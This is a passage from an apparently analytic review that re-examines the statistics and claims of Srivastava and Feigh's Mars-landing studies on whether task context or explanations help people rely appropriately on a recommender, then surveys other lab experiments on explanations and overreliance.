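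People without context therefore reached 90% by changing their minds. Context had its largest effect on how often people switched to the computer's answer (F(2,82) = 18.95, p < 0.0001), and the researchers interpret the switching by people without context as overreliance. But it can't have been overreliance in phase 1, because the computer gave no wrong advice in that phase. Srivastava and colleagues partly acknowledged this in 2023, writing that agreeing with a computer that is always right may be seen as positive.

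The effect on switching also depends partly on initial accuracy. A group that goes from 70% to 90% correct must change at least 20% of its decisions, while a group that starts at 88% can improve by at most 12 points. By one of the relative measures, the context groups did worse. If we take the middle of each range as a rough average (72.5% without context and 87.5% with it) and assume that nobody abandoned a correct decision, people without context corrected about 64% of their initial errors after hearing the right answer, and people with context only 20%. Operators who have studied the situation may hold on to their mistakes more firmly, or the remaining mistakes may have been on hard cases, where anyone would have been stubborn. The Phase 1 results don't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that participants rejected about one correct recommendation in ten.

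Marking the charts made no significant difference to initial agreement (p = 0.09), final agreement or switching. In their slides, Srivastava and Feigh conclude that interacting with either the conditions or the charts helps, but interacting with both weakens performance. The tests for a combined effect gave p = 0.52 for initial agreement and p = 0.97 for final agreement, so there is no good reason to believe that interacting with both weakens performance.

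### Phase 2: a computer that failed in certain weather

For phase 2, the researchers recruited another 90 people and lowered the computer's accuracy to 60%. They chose 60% because earlier research had suggested that automation starts to affect people badly when its accuracy falls below about 70%. The computer failed in a particular kind of weather, and this condition was not disclosed.

Context no longer had a significant effect on initial agreement, which ranged from 60% to 75% without context and from 55% to 70% with it. It also did not significantly change final agreement over all ten landings (p = 0.08). But overall agreement can stay the same even when calibration improves, because agreeing more often with right advice raises it and agreeing less often with wrong advice lowers it.

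As participants received more context, their agreement with correct recommendations rose towards 100% and their agreement with wrong ones fell towards 40%. The fall was significant (F(2,82) = 8.1, p = 0.0006). This is the best evidence in either phase that context reduces overreliance, though participants who had seen the weather still accepted about two in five wrong recommendations.

The table lists the tests of context from both phases. The last column gives partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size. It is the share of the variation between participants that context accounts for, setting aside the other factors in the model, and is calculated from the F value as 2F / (2F + 82).

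| Outcome | F(2,82) | p | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, initial agreement | 10.43 | 0.0001 | 20% |
| Phase 1, final agreement | 0.08 | 0.93 | under 1% |
| Phase 1, switching to the computer's answer | 18.95 | < 0.0001 | 32% |
| Phase 2, initial agreement | 1.58 | 0.21 | 4% |
| Phase 2, final agreement | 2.60 | 0.08 | 6% |
| Phase 2, final agreement when the computer was wrong | 8.12 | 0.0006 | 17% |

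The effect in the last row is substantial, but it comes from only four decisions per person. Each participant could score only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so the 40% figure is rough.

Srivastava and Feigh reported joint performance in phase 2 in 2024, when they reused the data for their comparison with explanations. About 70% of final decisions were correct without context and about 80% with it. If people with context accepted 40% of wrong recommendations and made the correct decision in 80% of landings, they must have accepted about 93% of correct ones. Both groups did better than the 60% they would have scored by always following the computer.

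It is less clear that the computer helped the people with context. In phase 1, similar people with the same screens and charts made correct decisions 80% to 95% of the time before they heard any recommendation. In phase 2, the people with context made correct final decisions about 80% of the time, after hearing recommendations that were wrong 40% of the time. If the scenarios were equally difficult, the recommendations were useless or slightly harmful to them. Neither phase included a group with context and no computer, which would have settled the question.

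The low accuracy also makes the benefit of context look bigger than it would be with a good recommender. Suppose context cuts the acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 40% and changes nothing else. Joint performance then rises by eight percentage points if the computer is right 60% of the time, but by only one point if it is right 95% of the time. A one-point gain may still be worthwhile if the errors are fatal.

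### Did participants find the error boundary?

Srivastava and colleagues claim that context helped people discern the recommender's error boundary, the conditions that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They go further in the abstract of the 2024 journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, writing that participants could pinpoint the limits of the computer's capabilities.

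The evidence for this is that participants agreed with the computer less often when it was wrong. A simpler explanation is that people who are good at judging landings disagree with bad advice more often, whether or not they have noticed that it comes in a particular kind of weather. Participants also had little chance to discover the pattern, since they got no feedback during the ten landings. They could suspect an error only when the computer contradicted their own view.

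Two checks would be more convincing. The researchers could describe the weather and ask people to predict whether the computer will be right, before it gives any advice. They could also check whether people accepted less wrong advice in their last few landings than in their first few, as they should if they were learning where the computer fails. The researchers report agreement, changes of decision, and questionnaires on workload and trust, none of which shows whether people learned this.

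The claim is even harder to assess because the computer judged the conditions correctly. Srivastava and colleagues describe the computer's errors as "all risky" and say they designed them so that novices could detect them. If this means that the computer recommended landing in bad weather, then participants with context saw it rate the conditions as risky and, a minute later, recommend going ahead. They could catch the error by noticing the contradiction, without understanding dust storms. People without context never saw the first judgment. A real recommender that handles storms badly may well misjudge the conditions too, in which case its operators would see no contradiction to warn them.

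The reduction in overreliance is still real, but it could come from the weather screen, the act of judging the risk, or the computer's own assessment of the conditions. Every participant with context got all three, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The difference matters to a designer because a prompt to pause and think takes almost no work to add, whereas choosing and displaying the right facts can be a large project.

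### Workload and trust

After the ten landings, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a standard questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, effort, frustration and their own performance. In phase 1, those with context reported more effort but less frustration, and thought they had performed better. Marking the charts led people to find the task more demanding and more frustrating, and to rate their own performance lower.

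In phase 2, the benefits of context faded, but it still raised mental demand (F = 6.5) and effort (F = 3.6), both above the value of about 3.1 needed for significance with these group sizes. It had no significant effect on frustration (F = 0.7) or perceived performance (F = 0.5). Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless write that context raised people's confidence in their own performance in both phases, which their test doesn't support for phase 2. They also write that frustration goes up when people have context and an unreliable computer, which the test doesn't support either.

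The claim about trust has a more serious version of the same problem. In the abstract of the 2023 paper, the researchers state that context "accurately calibrated the human operator's trust in the recommender", and they repeat the claim in the journal version. They measured trust with a questionnaire on a scale from −3 to 3. In phase 1, trust in the computer's capabilities hardly varied with context. In phase 2, it fell slightly as context increased, but the effect was not significant (p = 0.48). In their discussion section, they write that the computer's reliability affected trust but context did not.

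If context calibrated trust, it would raise trust in the reliable computer, lower it in the unreliable one, or both. Srivastava and Feigh predicted the increase in their 2022 slides, but the phase 1 data don't show it. The decrease is indistinguishable from chance. Context could still affect trust somewhat, because ninety people who each answered a questionnaire once, after ten landings, may be too few to detect a small change. But these results don't support the claim that context helps people trust the computers "accurately".

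On a charitable reading, the researchers use "trust" to mean reliance, and their claim only repeats the finding about wrong recommendations. A more interesting possibility is that context changed people's reliance on the computer without changing their trust in it. People with context rejected more bad advice but reported about the same trust, as one would expect if context improved their judgment of landings without changing their opinion of the computer.

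Participants also rated their general faith in people and in technology before they began. Neither rating significantly predicted agreement or switching in either phase.

### Was it situation awareness?

According to the researchers, context works by giving the operator and the computer a shared awareness of the situation. They measured this awareness only indirectly, as the rate at which participants' initial decisions matched the computer's, and called it "final shared situation awareness." In phase 1 this rate is the same as accuracy. In phase 2 the measure is stranger, because when the computer misjudges a landing, participants count as sharing its awareness only if they make the same mistake.

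The main difficulty, as Srivastava and colleagues concede in the 2023 paper, is that they cannot verify that context increased situation awareness. They had no way to measure it in people who neither saw the screens nor marked the charts. Instead, they infer the increase from performance, arguing that better performance can be attributed to better shared awareness because research on shared mental models links shared understanding to good teamwork.

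But other things also improve performance, including extra time and a reliable second opinion about the weather. The inference assumes what the experiment was supposed to show. A fairer test would ask everyone the same questions. The charts partly reflect the conditions, so the researchers could ask even people without the screens how risky they thought the landing site was, and compare their answers with those of the context groups.

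The researchers also acknowledge that the task was simple, that the participants were novices who worked with the computer only briefly, and that the errors were designed to be detectable. The last limitation probably matters most for a working system, where the worst errors may be ones that the operator cannot detect from the screen.

### Robot teams and different displays

The same group extended the idea to teams of humans and robots in *The Effects of Inaccurate Decision-Support Systems on Structured Shared Decision-Making* (Kolb, Srivastava and Feigh, 2023). In 2024, Srivastava and Feigh cited that paper and the two Mars phases as evidence that context improves people's judgment and the team's performance, regardless of the AI's accuracy. They summarized all three together and gave no separate figures for robots, so the 2023 paper adds little support to the Mars results.

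The other follow-up, by Srivastava, Kolb and Feigh in January 2024, kept the Mars landing but changed the displays, in case the earlier results depended on three particular pictures of satellites, storms and angles. Some displays showed the conditions more abstractly than the original screens, and others showed them in more detail. According to Srivastava and Feigh's summary, task performance, shared situation awareness and trust were maintained across the levels of abstraction. They conclude that context helps even when it is abstract or comes "in overwhelming levels of detail".

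That conclusion would be useful to designers, who often have to choose between showing a simple risk rating and showing the underlying data. It would also answer part of the concern about information overload. But finding no differences between displays shows that they work equally well only if the experiment was large enough to detect a difference that matters. The trust result was also to be expected, because adding context had no detectable effect on trust in the first two phases, so redrawing it was unlikely to have one. And participants in the original task could take as long as they liked over three screens, which made overload less likely to appear.

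## The direct comparison of task context and explanations

The earlier Mars experiments compared operators who had task context with operators who had none, so they could not show whether an explanation would have helped as much. Srivastava and Feigh took up that question in September 2024. They kept the landing task, added groups who received a reason with the computer's advice, and predicted that context would do about as well as explanations for both joint performance and trust. If so, they argued, designers could show operators the recommender's inputs instead of explaining its algorithm, which is expensive. Showing the inputs would also suit companies that want to keep their models secret.

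No journal version, replication or published reply seems to have followed. Georgia Tech's lab news from 2025 lists related work, including a workshop paper on how people interpret an AI's confidence scores, but nothing that extends this comparison. Because there is only one experiment, its details matter a lot.

### The four groups

The analysis covers 180 participants in four groups. One group had no support, one had context, one had an explanation, and one had both. Within each group, some people only looked at the charts and others also had to mark them. As in phase 2, everyone did ten landings with a computer that was right 60% of the time and failed in a certain kind of weather.

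The explanation was a single sentence, such as the one about risky heating and bad acceleration and landing charts. It appeared with the computer's advice, after the participant had made a first decision.

Srivastava and Feigh produced these sentences to justify the computer's advice whether or not it was right. Each sentence cited two or three charts, which supported the advice when it was right and were "contradicting or ambiguous" when it was wrong. If the computer wrongly recommended landing, for example, the sentence might have cited a heating chart as a reason to land even though the chart was in the risky range or close to it.

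None of the sentences was about the weather, although the weather determined when the computer failed.

### Results

People without support made the right final decision in about 70% of landings, and people given context, an explanation, or both did so in about 80%. Each supported group did significantly better than the unsupported group, but the supported groups did not differ significantly from one another.

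Final agreement with the computer was closer to 60% in the supported groups, but the difference was not significant. With support, agreement rose towards 100% when the advice was right and fell towards 40% when it was wrong.

Srivastava and Feigh also measured "sway", meaning how often people changed their first decision to match the computer's. People given only an explanation switched slightly more often than people given context, with or without an explanation.

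The table gives the published tests for these three outcomes, with one p value corrected.

| Outcome | Support method, F(3,172) | Marking the charts, F(1,172) | Interaction of the two, F(3,172) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement | 2.02 (p = 0.11) | 0.23 (p = 0.63) | 1.34 (p = 0.26) |
| Joint performance | 8.79 (p < 0.0001) | 6.20 (p = 0.014) | 1.86 (p = 0.14) |
| Switching to the computer's answer | 3.47 (p ≈ 0.02, printed as < 0.0001) | 2.35 (p = 0.13) | 0.56 (p = 0.64) |

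The timing results are hard to use. Srivastava and Feigh report that participants without support took about three seconds per landing. That is too short to read six charts and enter two decisions, so either the unit is wrong or the timer covered only part of the task. The order of the groups is more believable. Any support added time, and marking the charts added more.

On the workload questionnaire, the only significant differences were in mental demand, between the support methods and no support. Context was slightly more demanding than an explanation and took slightly more effort, while frustration and perceived performance were about the same for both. Srivastava and Feigh write in their abstract that both methods improved people's confidence in their own decisions, but ratings of perceived performance rose only slightly, and not significantly.

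Trust in the computer's capabilities averaged close to 1 in every group, on a scale from −3 to 3. It was slightly higher among people without support, but again the difference was not significant. So there is no sign that a sentence defending the computer's advice increased trust. Among people who had only an explanation, those who marked the charts reported more trust than those who just looked at them. Srivastava and Feigh suggest that marking helped them understand the advice, but they report no test of this difference.

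### Checking the statistics

The switching result contains a misprint. Srivastava and Feigh give F(3,172) = 3.47 with p below 0.0001, but that F value corresponds to a p of about 0.02. The wrong p-value may be left over from the phase 1 paper by Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, where a table with the same title gives an F of 18.95 and a p below 0.0001. A p of 0.02 is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Srivastava and Feigh tested three outcomes, and a standard correction for multiple tests would make the result borderline.

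The test also shows only whether the four groups differ in some way. The difference could come mostly from the people with no support, who in phase 1 had switched much more than people with context. Srivastava and Feigh don't report a separate test of whether switching differed between explanations and context, the comparison they base their conclusion on.

A bigger problem is that they concluded that context and explanations lead to similar joint performance because they found no significant difference between the two. A small experiment can easily miss a real difference, and since they had hypothesised that there would be no important difference, a weak test favoured their hypothesis.

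They don't give group sizes or margins of error, but the published F value allows a rough estimate. Suppose each group had 45 people and the averages were exactly 70%, 80%, 80% and 80%. The overall average is then 77.5%, and the variation between groups is

45 × (7.5² + 2.5² + 2.5² + 2.5²) / 3 = 1,125

Dividing this by the F value of 8.79 gives a variance of about 128 within the groups, or a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups is

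1.96 × 11.3 × √(2/45) ≈ 4.7 points

Context could be almost five points better or worse than explanations, and the experiment would probably not have detected the difference. A difference of that size is nearly half the ten-point benefit attributed to having any support. To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then show that the real difference is smaller.

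Srivastava and Feigh also write that only the support method had a significant effect on joint performance, but their table gives p = 0.014 for marking the charts. On the assumptions above, with half of the participants marking, the effect is about four points, but they don't state its direction. Marking probably helped, because in phase 2 Srivastava and colleagues found somewhat better final performance among people who marked the charts, though the difference wasn't significant. This would be useful to a designer because asking people to grade each chart requires no extra data or explanation software, although it takes operators' time.

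The description of the model contains a smaller discrepancy. Srivastava and Feigh write that the model included ratings of each participant's general faith in people and in technology, but they seem to have left these ratings out. With 180 people in eight subgroups, including both ratings would leave 170 degrees of freedom for error, and the published tests have 172. The omission probably makes little difference, since neither rating predicted performance in the earlier phases.

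### Did context reduce overreliance more than explanations did?

In their abstract, Srivastava and Feigh write that people who saw context were less prone to over-rely on the recommender. As evidence they cite the switching measure, which counts every change towards the computer's answer equally, whether a commander corrects a mistake after hearing good advice or abandons a correct decision after hearing bad advice.

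The measure also has two definitions. The methods section defines it as the share of initial disagreements that end with the participant switching, and the results section as the share of all decisions that change to match the computer's. These definitions can rank people in opposite orders. If one commander disagrees with the computer in two of ten landings and switches in one, while another disagrees in five of ten and switches in two, the first has the higher rate under the methods definition (50% versus 40%) but the lower rate under the results definition (10% versus 20%).

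Even with a consistent definition, people with only an explanation had more reason to switch. Before their first decision, they had seen only the same charts as the unsupported group. The explanation could improve their performance only by changing their minds afterwards or by keeping them from a bad change. Context could improve the first decision, leaving fewer mistakes to correct. Counting switches as overreliance therefore treats the main way an explanation can help as a fault.

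Srivastava and Feigh could have separated helpful switches from harmful ones with data they already had. In a task with two options, a switch turns a wrong decision into a right one or the reverse. If *S* is the number of switches to the computer's answer per 100 decisions, and *G* is the gain in accuracy between the first and final decisions, in percentage points, then

harmful switches per 100 decisions = (*S* − *G*) / 2

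as long as nobody switches away from the computer's answer. If people switch 12 times and gain 10 points, one switch was harmful and 11 were helpful. If they switch 12 times and gain only two points, five were harmful. But the paper doesn't give the accuracy of first decisions, so a reader can't do this calculation for any of the groups.

Other researchers report the two kinds of switch separately. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calculates the switch rate over all cases where the person's first decision differs from the AI's prediction. Within those cases, overreliance is how often the person switches when the AI is wrong, and underreliance is how often they refuse to switch when it is right. Of these three measures, Srivastava and Feigh tested only the switch rate. The three outcomes they tested were agreement, accuracy and switching, which Raees and Papangelis considered insufficient on their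 own when selecting studies of appropriate reliance.

The most relevant result is how often people accepted wrong recommendations. Srivastava and Feigh plot this for all four groups and describe the same trend for context and for explanations, but they don't test the differences. From this plot they conclude that either method improves people's understanding of the computer. Overreliance fell significantly in phase 2, but that result can't replace the missing test because it compared different amounts of context and involved no explanations.

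The average scores limit how much reliance could have differed between people with context and people with explanations. On the phase 2 figures, people with context scored 80% by accepting about 93% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones. If people with an explanation also scored exactly 80% but were more inclined to accept advice of either kind, they could at most have accepted all the right recommendations and half of the wrong ones. So with equal joint performance, context could have reduced overreliance by at most about ten points compared with explanations, and explanations would then have reduced underreliance by about seven.

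The experiment doesn't show that this difference exists, but a difference of that size could matter. If the computer's errors, which the researchers called "all risky", were recommendations to land in bad weather, accepting wrong advice might destroy the probe, while rejecting right advice might only delay a landing. An agency might then prefer context even if both methods gave the same percentage of correct decisions.

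### Did context users find the error boundary?

Srivastava and Feigh also write that people with context were better at identifying the conditions in which the computer erred, but they report no result that shows this. As in phase 2, they recorded whether people rejected bad recommendations, not whether people knew what those recommendations had in common.

*Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* makes a similar claim, but it also can't show whether operators did better with task context or with explanations, because it had no explanation group.

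The design would have made any such comparison one-sided, because the computer failed in a certain kind of weather and only people with context saw the weather. Someone with just the charts and an explanation might have noticed that the computer's advice sometimes didn't fit the charts, but could hardly have found out that storms were the reason.

This also limits what designers can learn about explanations from the experiment. In theory, explanations are most useful when the problem lies in how a recommender reasons, such as when it relies on an irrelevant input. The Mars computer had no such flaw because Srivastava and Feigh fixed its answers in advance. Its explanations also did not describe whatever made it fail in bad weather.

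### Two rounds of recruitment

The no-support and context data came from the earlier experiments, while the two groups with explanations were new. Srivastava and Feigh cite both the 2022 paper and the 2024 journal article as sources for the reused data, but they also state that the computer was right 60% of the time in all the data. The computer in the 2022 paper was always right, so the reused data must come from phase 2.

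Arranging the four averages by who took part shows why this matters:

| | Earlier volunteers, no explanation | New volunteers, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No context | about 70% | about 80% |
| Context | about 80% | about 80% |

The researchers randomly assigned people to groups within each column, so comparisons within a column are fair apart from chance. Comparisons between columns may not be, because everyone who received an explanation joined in the later round. If these new volunteers were five points better at the task for some other reason, such as more careful reading, the explanation would have added five points rather than ten. The paper's main comparison, between context and explanations, runs diagonally across the table, so it mixes the effect of the support with any difference between the volunteers.

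Srivastava and Feigh used the same recruitment platform and the same scenarios in both rounds, which makes a large difference less likely. But samples from such platforms can be uneven, as in phase 1, where Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh had 70 women and 20 men. The practice test, which people took after joining a group, adds to the uncertainty.

The reused data also mean that the ten-point benefit of context in the 2024 paper is the earlier result, from the same people, rather than a confirmation of it. The only new randomised comparison, in the right-hand column, is between an explanation alone and an explanation with context. Adding context to the explanation did not significantly improve joint performance, though people with both switched to the computer's answer slightly less often than people with just an explanation, as they would if context had already improved their first decisions.

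On the rounded figures, context added ten points for people who had no explanation and zero for people who had one. Perhaps either kind of support is enough to catch the errors that novices can catch in this task, and the rest are too hard for them. The theory that context and explanations complement each other predicts a larger benefit from having both. But it assumes that operators can learn something from the explanation about when the recommender fails, which wasn't possible with these explanations.

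### Hints in the support itself

As in the earlier phases, participants with context also had a pause to assess the conditions and then saw the computer's judgment of them, which was always correct. Any help from the pause or the computer's judgment therefore counts as a benefit of context in the comparison with explanations.

The explanations may also have hinted at whether the advice was right, because the researchers cited different kinds of charts for right and wrong advice. An attentive participant could compare the explanation with the charts it named and doubt the advice if they didn't match. LIME and SHAP can't vary their explanations according to whether the advice is right, because they work from the recommender and its inputs and have no access to the correct answer. A real system's explanation of a wrong recommendation may therefore cite factors that look entirely convincing.

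Guo, Ustun and Hullman proved that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who has the inputs and the advice. Their proof doesn't fully apply here, because the experimenters also used the correct answer when writing the explanatory sentences and the computer's judgment of the conditions. Part of the benefit of both methods may therefore have come from the experimenters' knowledge of which landings were safe, and there is no way to tell whether they gave more of it to one group than to the other.

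Both methods may therefore look better than they would in practice. But Srivastava and Feigh tested a poor form of explanation, a sentence that always supported the recommendation and so gave the operator no direct reason to reject it. They could instead have listed the charts for and against landing, or shown how much weight the computer gave to each chart. They acknowledge that they tried only one kind of explanation and didn't compare context with other ways of supporting human judgment.

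### What survives

The experiment still provides good evidence that support helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. One reason is that the computer's low accuracy made it hard for people to improve by simply agreeing more. At 60% accuracy, a person who becomes ten points more likely to accept any recommendation gains six points on the right ones and loses four on the wrong ones, for a net gain of two. Improving joint performance by ten points this way would take a 50-point rise in acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations. Agreement didn't rise in the supported groups, so they must have become more selective.

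Such a gain would be harder to interpret with a more accurate recommender, so the Mars result is more encouraging than the one in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right 75% of the time. Between two of the conditions in that experiment, acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, the share of decisions with appropriate reliance still rose from 62% to 67%. But the researchers concluded that the conditions differed in how often people followed the AI, not in how well they told right advice from wrong.

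It also compares well with the results of other experiments. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found a negative impact and six found no explicit effect.

The gain from task context comes from a randomised comparison, but the context condition combined the facts with a pause and the computer's judgment of the conditions. The evidence for explanations is weaker because the unsupported group took part earlier. Still, it seems plausible that a sentence naming two or three charts would help novices who have six to read, especially if the named charts sometimes contradict the sentence.

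The experiment doesn't reliably show which method is better. The safest practical conclusion is that a designer who has easy access to the context shouldn't leave it out on the assumption that an explanation will help more. There is equally little reason to drop a useful explanation because context is available. Srivastava and Feigh suggest that context may also take fewer resources to provide. That could well be true where the recommender has only a few inputs, but they didn't measure the resources needed for either method.

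### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would recruit everyone in one round and assign them at random to the same four groups. It would also need a recommender with more than one kind of flaw. In the Mars task, the computer could make three kinds of mistake:

| Cause of the wrong recommendation | Could context reveal it? | Could an explanation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
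| The computer gives too little weight to dust storms | Yes, if the commander knows that storms are dangerous | Partly, by showing the low weight, but the commander also needs to know whether there is a storm |
| The computer relies on an irrelevant input, such as the site's catalogue number | Only indirectly, if the advice doesn't fit the conditions | Yes, by naming the input |
| A faulty sensor gives the computer and the weather screen the same false reading | No | No |

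Each method would then have a fair chance to help, and landings with the faulty sensor would show whether either one makes people overconfident when it can't help. An operator who sees the same inputs as the recommender may still not know how it uses them, and the second row would also test this weakness of shared task context.

The recommender should be a working model, and software should generate its explanations in the same way for right and wrong advice, without using the correct answer to choose what they cite. Before receiving advice, all participants should judge how risky the landing looks from whatever information they have, and none should see the computer's judgment of the conditions. Everyone would then have the same pause to think, and the context groups would differ only in the facts on their screens. An extra group with context but no advice from the computer would show whether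 the advice helps once people can see the situation.

Half of each group could make a single decision after seeing everything, as operators often do at work. The other half could decide before and after the advice, so the researchers could count helpful and harmful switches. They could use the four outcomes in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* for this. But the main results should be the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations in final decisions, because context can improve those decisions before the advice arrives.

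Ten landings per person are too few, since only four of them involve wrong advice. The participants in *Adjust for Trust* each worked through 30 problems. With a recommender that is right 60% of the time, 30 landings would include 12 wrong recommendations, enough to measure each person's overreliance in steps of about eight percentage points instead of 25. Some participants should work with a recommender that is right about 90% of the time, which is closer to a system an organisation would use, though they would need more landings to encounter as many errors.

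To claim that context and explanations are equivalent, the researchers would have to choose a margin in advance. For a 90% chance of showing that the two differ by less than five points, they would need about 110 people per group. For a margin of three points, they would need about 310. Both numbers assume that the true difference is zero and that people within a group vary as much as roughly estimated from the 2024 data. Having each person complete more landings would reduce the numbers somewhat.

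Testing the claim about the error boundary requires questions about new landings. After a training period with feedback, the researchers could describe the weather, the entry angle and the other inputs to every participant, including those who had only explanations, and ask whether the computer's advice will be right. Since everyone would see the same information during the test, the groups would differonly in what they had learned about the computer. Participants could also estimate how many of their own decisions were correct. *Knowing About Knowing* measures overconfidence by subtracting the actual number from such an estimate. This would test the claim about confidence better than a workload questionnaire.

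Srivastava and Feigh's claim would have strong support if context reduced the acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did for both the storm errors and the irrelevant input. A split result seems more likely, with context working better for the storm errors and explanations working better for the irrelevant input. Designers would then have to find out which kind of mistake a workplace's recommender tends to make before choosing between the two for its screen.

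## Laboratory experiments on explanations

The Mars experiment tested one kind of explanation, a sentence that always supported the computer's advice. Other researchers have tried highlighted words, SHAP values, heatmaps and rationales written by language models. They usually compare people who see a recommendation and an explanation with people who see only the recommendation. Guo and colleagues call the difference between the two groups the behavioural value of an explanation, meaning its causal effect on people's decisions. They distinguish this from the benefit someone could get by using the explanation perfectly. If an experiment finds no behavioural value, the explanation may have contained nothing useful, or people may have ignored or misread it.

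### More agreement with right and wrong advice

By 2020 several papers had reported that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in those papers the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one of them, people were 51% accurate at spotting fake reviews on their own and 75% accurate with help, but the AI alone was 87% accurate. In such a task, anything that makes people follow the AI's advice more often looks like an improvement.

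Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Some participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. Each condition had about 100 crowd workers, who earned a bonus for accuracy and got feedback after each answer. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was either words highlighted by LIME or a phrase picked by one of the researchers, and for the LSAT it was a short written argument.

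On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when LIME's highlights were added. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but the explanations made no significant difference, there or on the book reviews and the LSAT. Phrases chosen by the researcher did no better than those chosen by LIME.

These averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right, so on the beer reviews and the LSAT, accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, a one-point gain in accuracy when it is right offsets a loss of about five points when it is wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on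 those reviews for themselves and learned to rely on it less.

This was a demanding test of explanations because the group without them saw the AI's confidence scores, which were informative. In each set of reviews, the AI made seven of its eight mistakes on the 25 reviews where it was least confident. Its error rate was 28% in that half and 4% in the other.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that varied with the AI's confidence. When confidence was high, the explanation highlighted only words that supported the AI's answer. When it was low, the explanation also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. People then agreed less with the low-confidence advice, as intended, but they didn't become significantly more accurate. Even in the half of the reviews where its confidence was lower, the AI was right about 18 out of 25, so doubting it helped only if people could work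 out the answer themselves.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats overreliance as partly a strategic choice, because reading an explanation takes effort and people may reasonably skip one that saves them little work. In five studies, 731 people tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. When the task was harder, explanations reduced overreliance compared with advice alone. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and overreliance rose. A larger bonus for doing the task properly also reduced overreliance, and people were willing to give up some money to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to follow.

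Vasconcelos et al. deliberately varied the effort required within one kind of task, so their evidence is stronger than a comparison between unrelated experiments. But a maze is an unusually favourable case because anyone can check a proposed route by following it, which is much less work than finding one.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Changing when the advice appears can also reduce compliance. Clinicians have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgments. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how designers of AI tools have adopted such devices, known as cognitive forcing functions.

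Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs meant to make people think about an AI's advice before accepting it. The 199 participants chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. One design made people decide before they saw the AI's advice, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only on request. Together, the three designs led to significantly less overreliance than ordinary explanations. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

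That result covers the three devices together, so it is weaker evidence for deciding first alone. In phase 2 of the Mars study, all participants decided first, and even those with context accepted about two in five of the wrong recommendations.

A later experiment suggests why the technique has mixed effects. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues gave 27 master's students RAVEN matrices, visual puzzles in which one of eight options completes a pattern of shapes. The students answered and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, students switched 82% of the time if they had given the lowest confidence rating and 36% of the time if they had given the highest. This link remained after the researchers controlled for whether the student and the AI were right. If confidence makes people keep their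 answers, asking for a first answer will help those who are confident and right, but it may make those who are confident and wrong less likely to correct their mistakes.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

The same students then saw an explanation of each AI answer and could change their own answer again. The explanation was either a rationale written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the puzzle that had influenced the AI. The students' accuracy was 37.0% on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their average confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve.

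Two recent experiments don't support the conclusion in SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) that explanations "reliably raise confidence". In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the average confidence of about 200 people was between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale with either of two kinds of explanation or with none. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), confidence didn't differ significantly between people who made parole decisions with no AI, with an AI, and with an AI that gave fairness explanations.

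The parole experiment found no clear change in agreement with the AI either. Agreement was 58.9% without the explanations and 56.6% with them (p = 0.305), counting right and wrong advice together.

Cohen and colleagues reported results separately for right and wrong advice in two larger experiments. In the first, 100 students in five groups each solved ten hard RAVEN puzzles. One group worked alone. The other four saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the probability the AI assigned to each option. In the second, 80 students in four groups answered ten LSAT questions. They saw the AI's answer either by itself or with a language model's explanation, an expert's explanation, or probabilities. The researchers picked the items so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

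The table shows how often people agreed with correct answers and how often they replaced a wrong answer with the correct one, which the researchers call recovery. The first group's accuracy can be calculated from its other two figures.

| Task and support | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
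| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

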